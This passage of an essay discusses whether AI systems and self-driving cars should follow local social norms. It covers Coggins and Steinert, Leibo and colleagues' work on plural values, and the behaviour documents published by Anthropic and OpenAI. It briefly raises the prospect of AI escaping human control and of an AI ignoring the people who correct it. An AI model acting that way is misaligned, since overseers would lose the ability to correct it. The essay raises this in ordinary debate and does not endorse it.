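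They do suggest a way to estimate *p*. Silly rules can vary for any reason or none, while important rules should vary only for a reason, so an agent should expect a dress code to change at a border more often than a rule against speeding. The suggestion fails for "keep right", which is important by their definition but differs between countries largely through historical accident. Their advice that an agent should compromise on silly rules first when it can't follow every rule is more widely useful.

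### Should an agent copy a harmful custom?

Some local customs, such as rolling through stop signs, can harm people. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, criticise researchers who assume that a robot behaves well if it follows social norms. They accept that norms help people predict one another, so ignoring a norm can leave others unsure what to do. But they argue that a norm's popularity doesn't make it good. Most white Americans once supported racial segregation, and a robot that took its norms from a majority vote then would have helped enforce it.

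A norm may not even be popular. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict housing segregation. A robot that learns from what people do, or say in public, may follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, which gives each of them one more reason to think that everyone else approves.

Asking people what they want may not avoid the problem. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company whose staff believe in treating men and women equally but pay more attention to male voices. If the company asked them to design a robot, they might give it a male voice for issuing orders and a female one for helping people.

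There is a strong reason to follow a custom when people rely on it and would be worse off if even one car broke it. A car that keeps right in Britain endangers everyone who expects it on the left. Refusing to squeeze past cyclists only delays the drivers behind by a few seconds, and it makes the cyclists safer. The argument for following local practice is therefore much stronger for the side of the road than for close passes. Some people would also object if a robot ignored segregation, but their objection isn't a good reason to treat others unjustly.

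### One set of values or many?

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) question whether AI should aim at a single set of human values. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people would eventually agree on ethics if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They propose treating moral disagreement as permanent and designing AI to help people live together despite it.

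They recommend giving AI systems more information about their surroundings, letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, and updating those norms through continual feedback. They also recommend dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

Their argument relies on the same difficulty the supervised car faces. They think people generally can't tell which of their own rules other cultures would also accept, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. They dismiss Turiel's work with children as already rebutted, although the encyclopedia entry they cite leaves the question open. Their claim is more convincing for rules that are less obvious than the rule against hitting.

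Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They defend rules that protect coexistence, including the condemnation of war crimes, as practical principles people have built, not as timeless truths. They would also let the company that provides a base model keep fundamental safety limits, while other developers adapt the model to each community.

One objection to the forum version of *Societal and technological progress* was that it misrepresents its opponents. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, is meant to act only where human values agree. The authors replied that somebody has to decide where values agree, and that people from another culture may see no difference between that decision and having foreign values forced on them.

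Another commenter would oppose practices they regarded as moral atrocities, even where a community considered them essential to its culture. A third expected AI to become so powerful that people would soon lose control of it, which made discussion of appropriate behaviour seem irrelevant. The authors answered that inappropriate behaviour will do more harm as people give AI more authority, so lessons from today's chatbots will still apply. That answer is weaker if an AI can ignore the people who correct it. The essay calls for feedback systems that withstand manipulation but doesn't show how to build them.

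In practice, both sides would allow some fixed limits, so much of the dispute is about who sets them. Drivers in a country might vote for cars that squeeze past bicycles, but cyclists are part of the same community and would probably vote differently. A community vote therefore doesn't settle the matter until somebody has decided how much to protect the people who lose it.

### What developers tell their models

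Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both combine firm limits with judgment about the situation. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic aims for a model that has good values and is good at its job. Anthropic wants people from many ethical traditions to recognise Claude's conduct as sensible and "culturally savvy", in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude must also stay within a set of hard constraints. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Axios that ethical disagreement is real but that "there is a kind of shared ethic" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

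The constitution also explains why Anthropic often prefers judgment to rules. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes, it describes rules as predictable but warns that they can lead to poor outcomes "when followed rigidly". A model makes this kind of mistake when it keeps applying a correction after the reason for it is gone.

In earlier work on public input, OpenAI said there will "likely never be a single AI behavior set" that suits everyone. It revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional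 norms. The revision also adds a default on following relevant social norms and a section on using context to understand what people want.

The word "relevant" leaves the model to judge which norms apply. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example might present a correction from a manager in one country, then the same task for an office in another, and explain which parts of the correction the model should keep.
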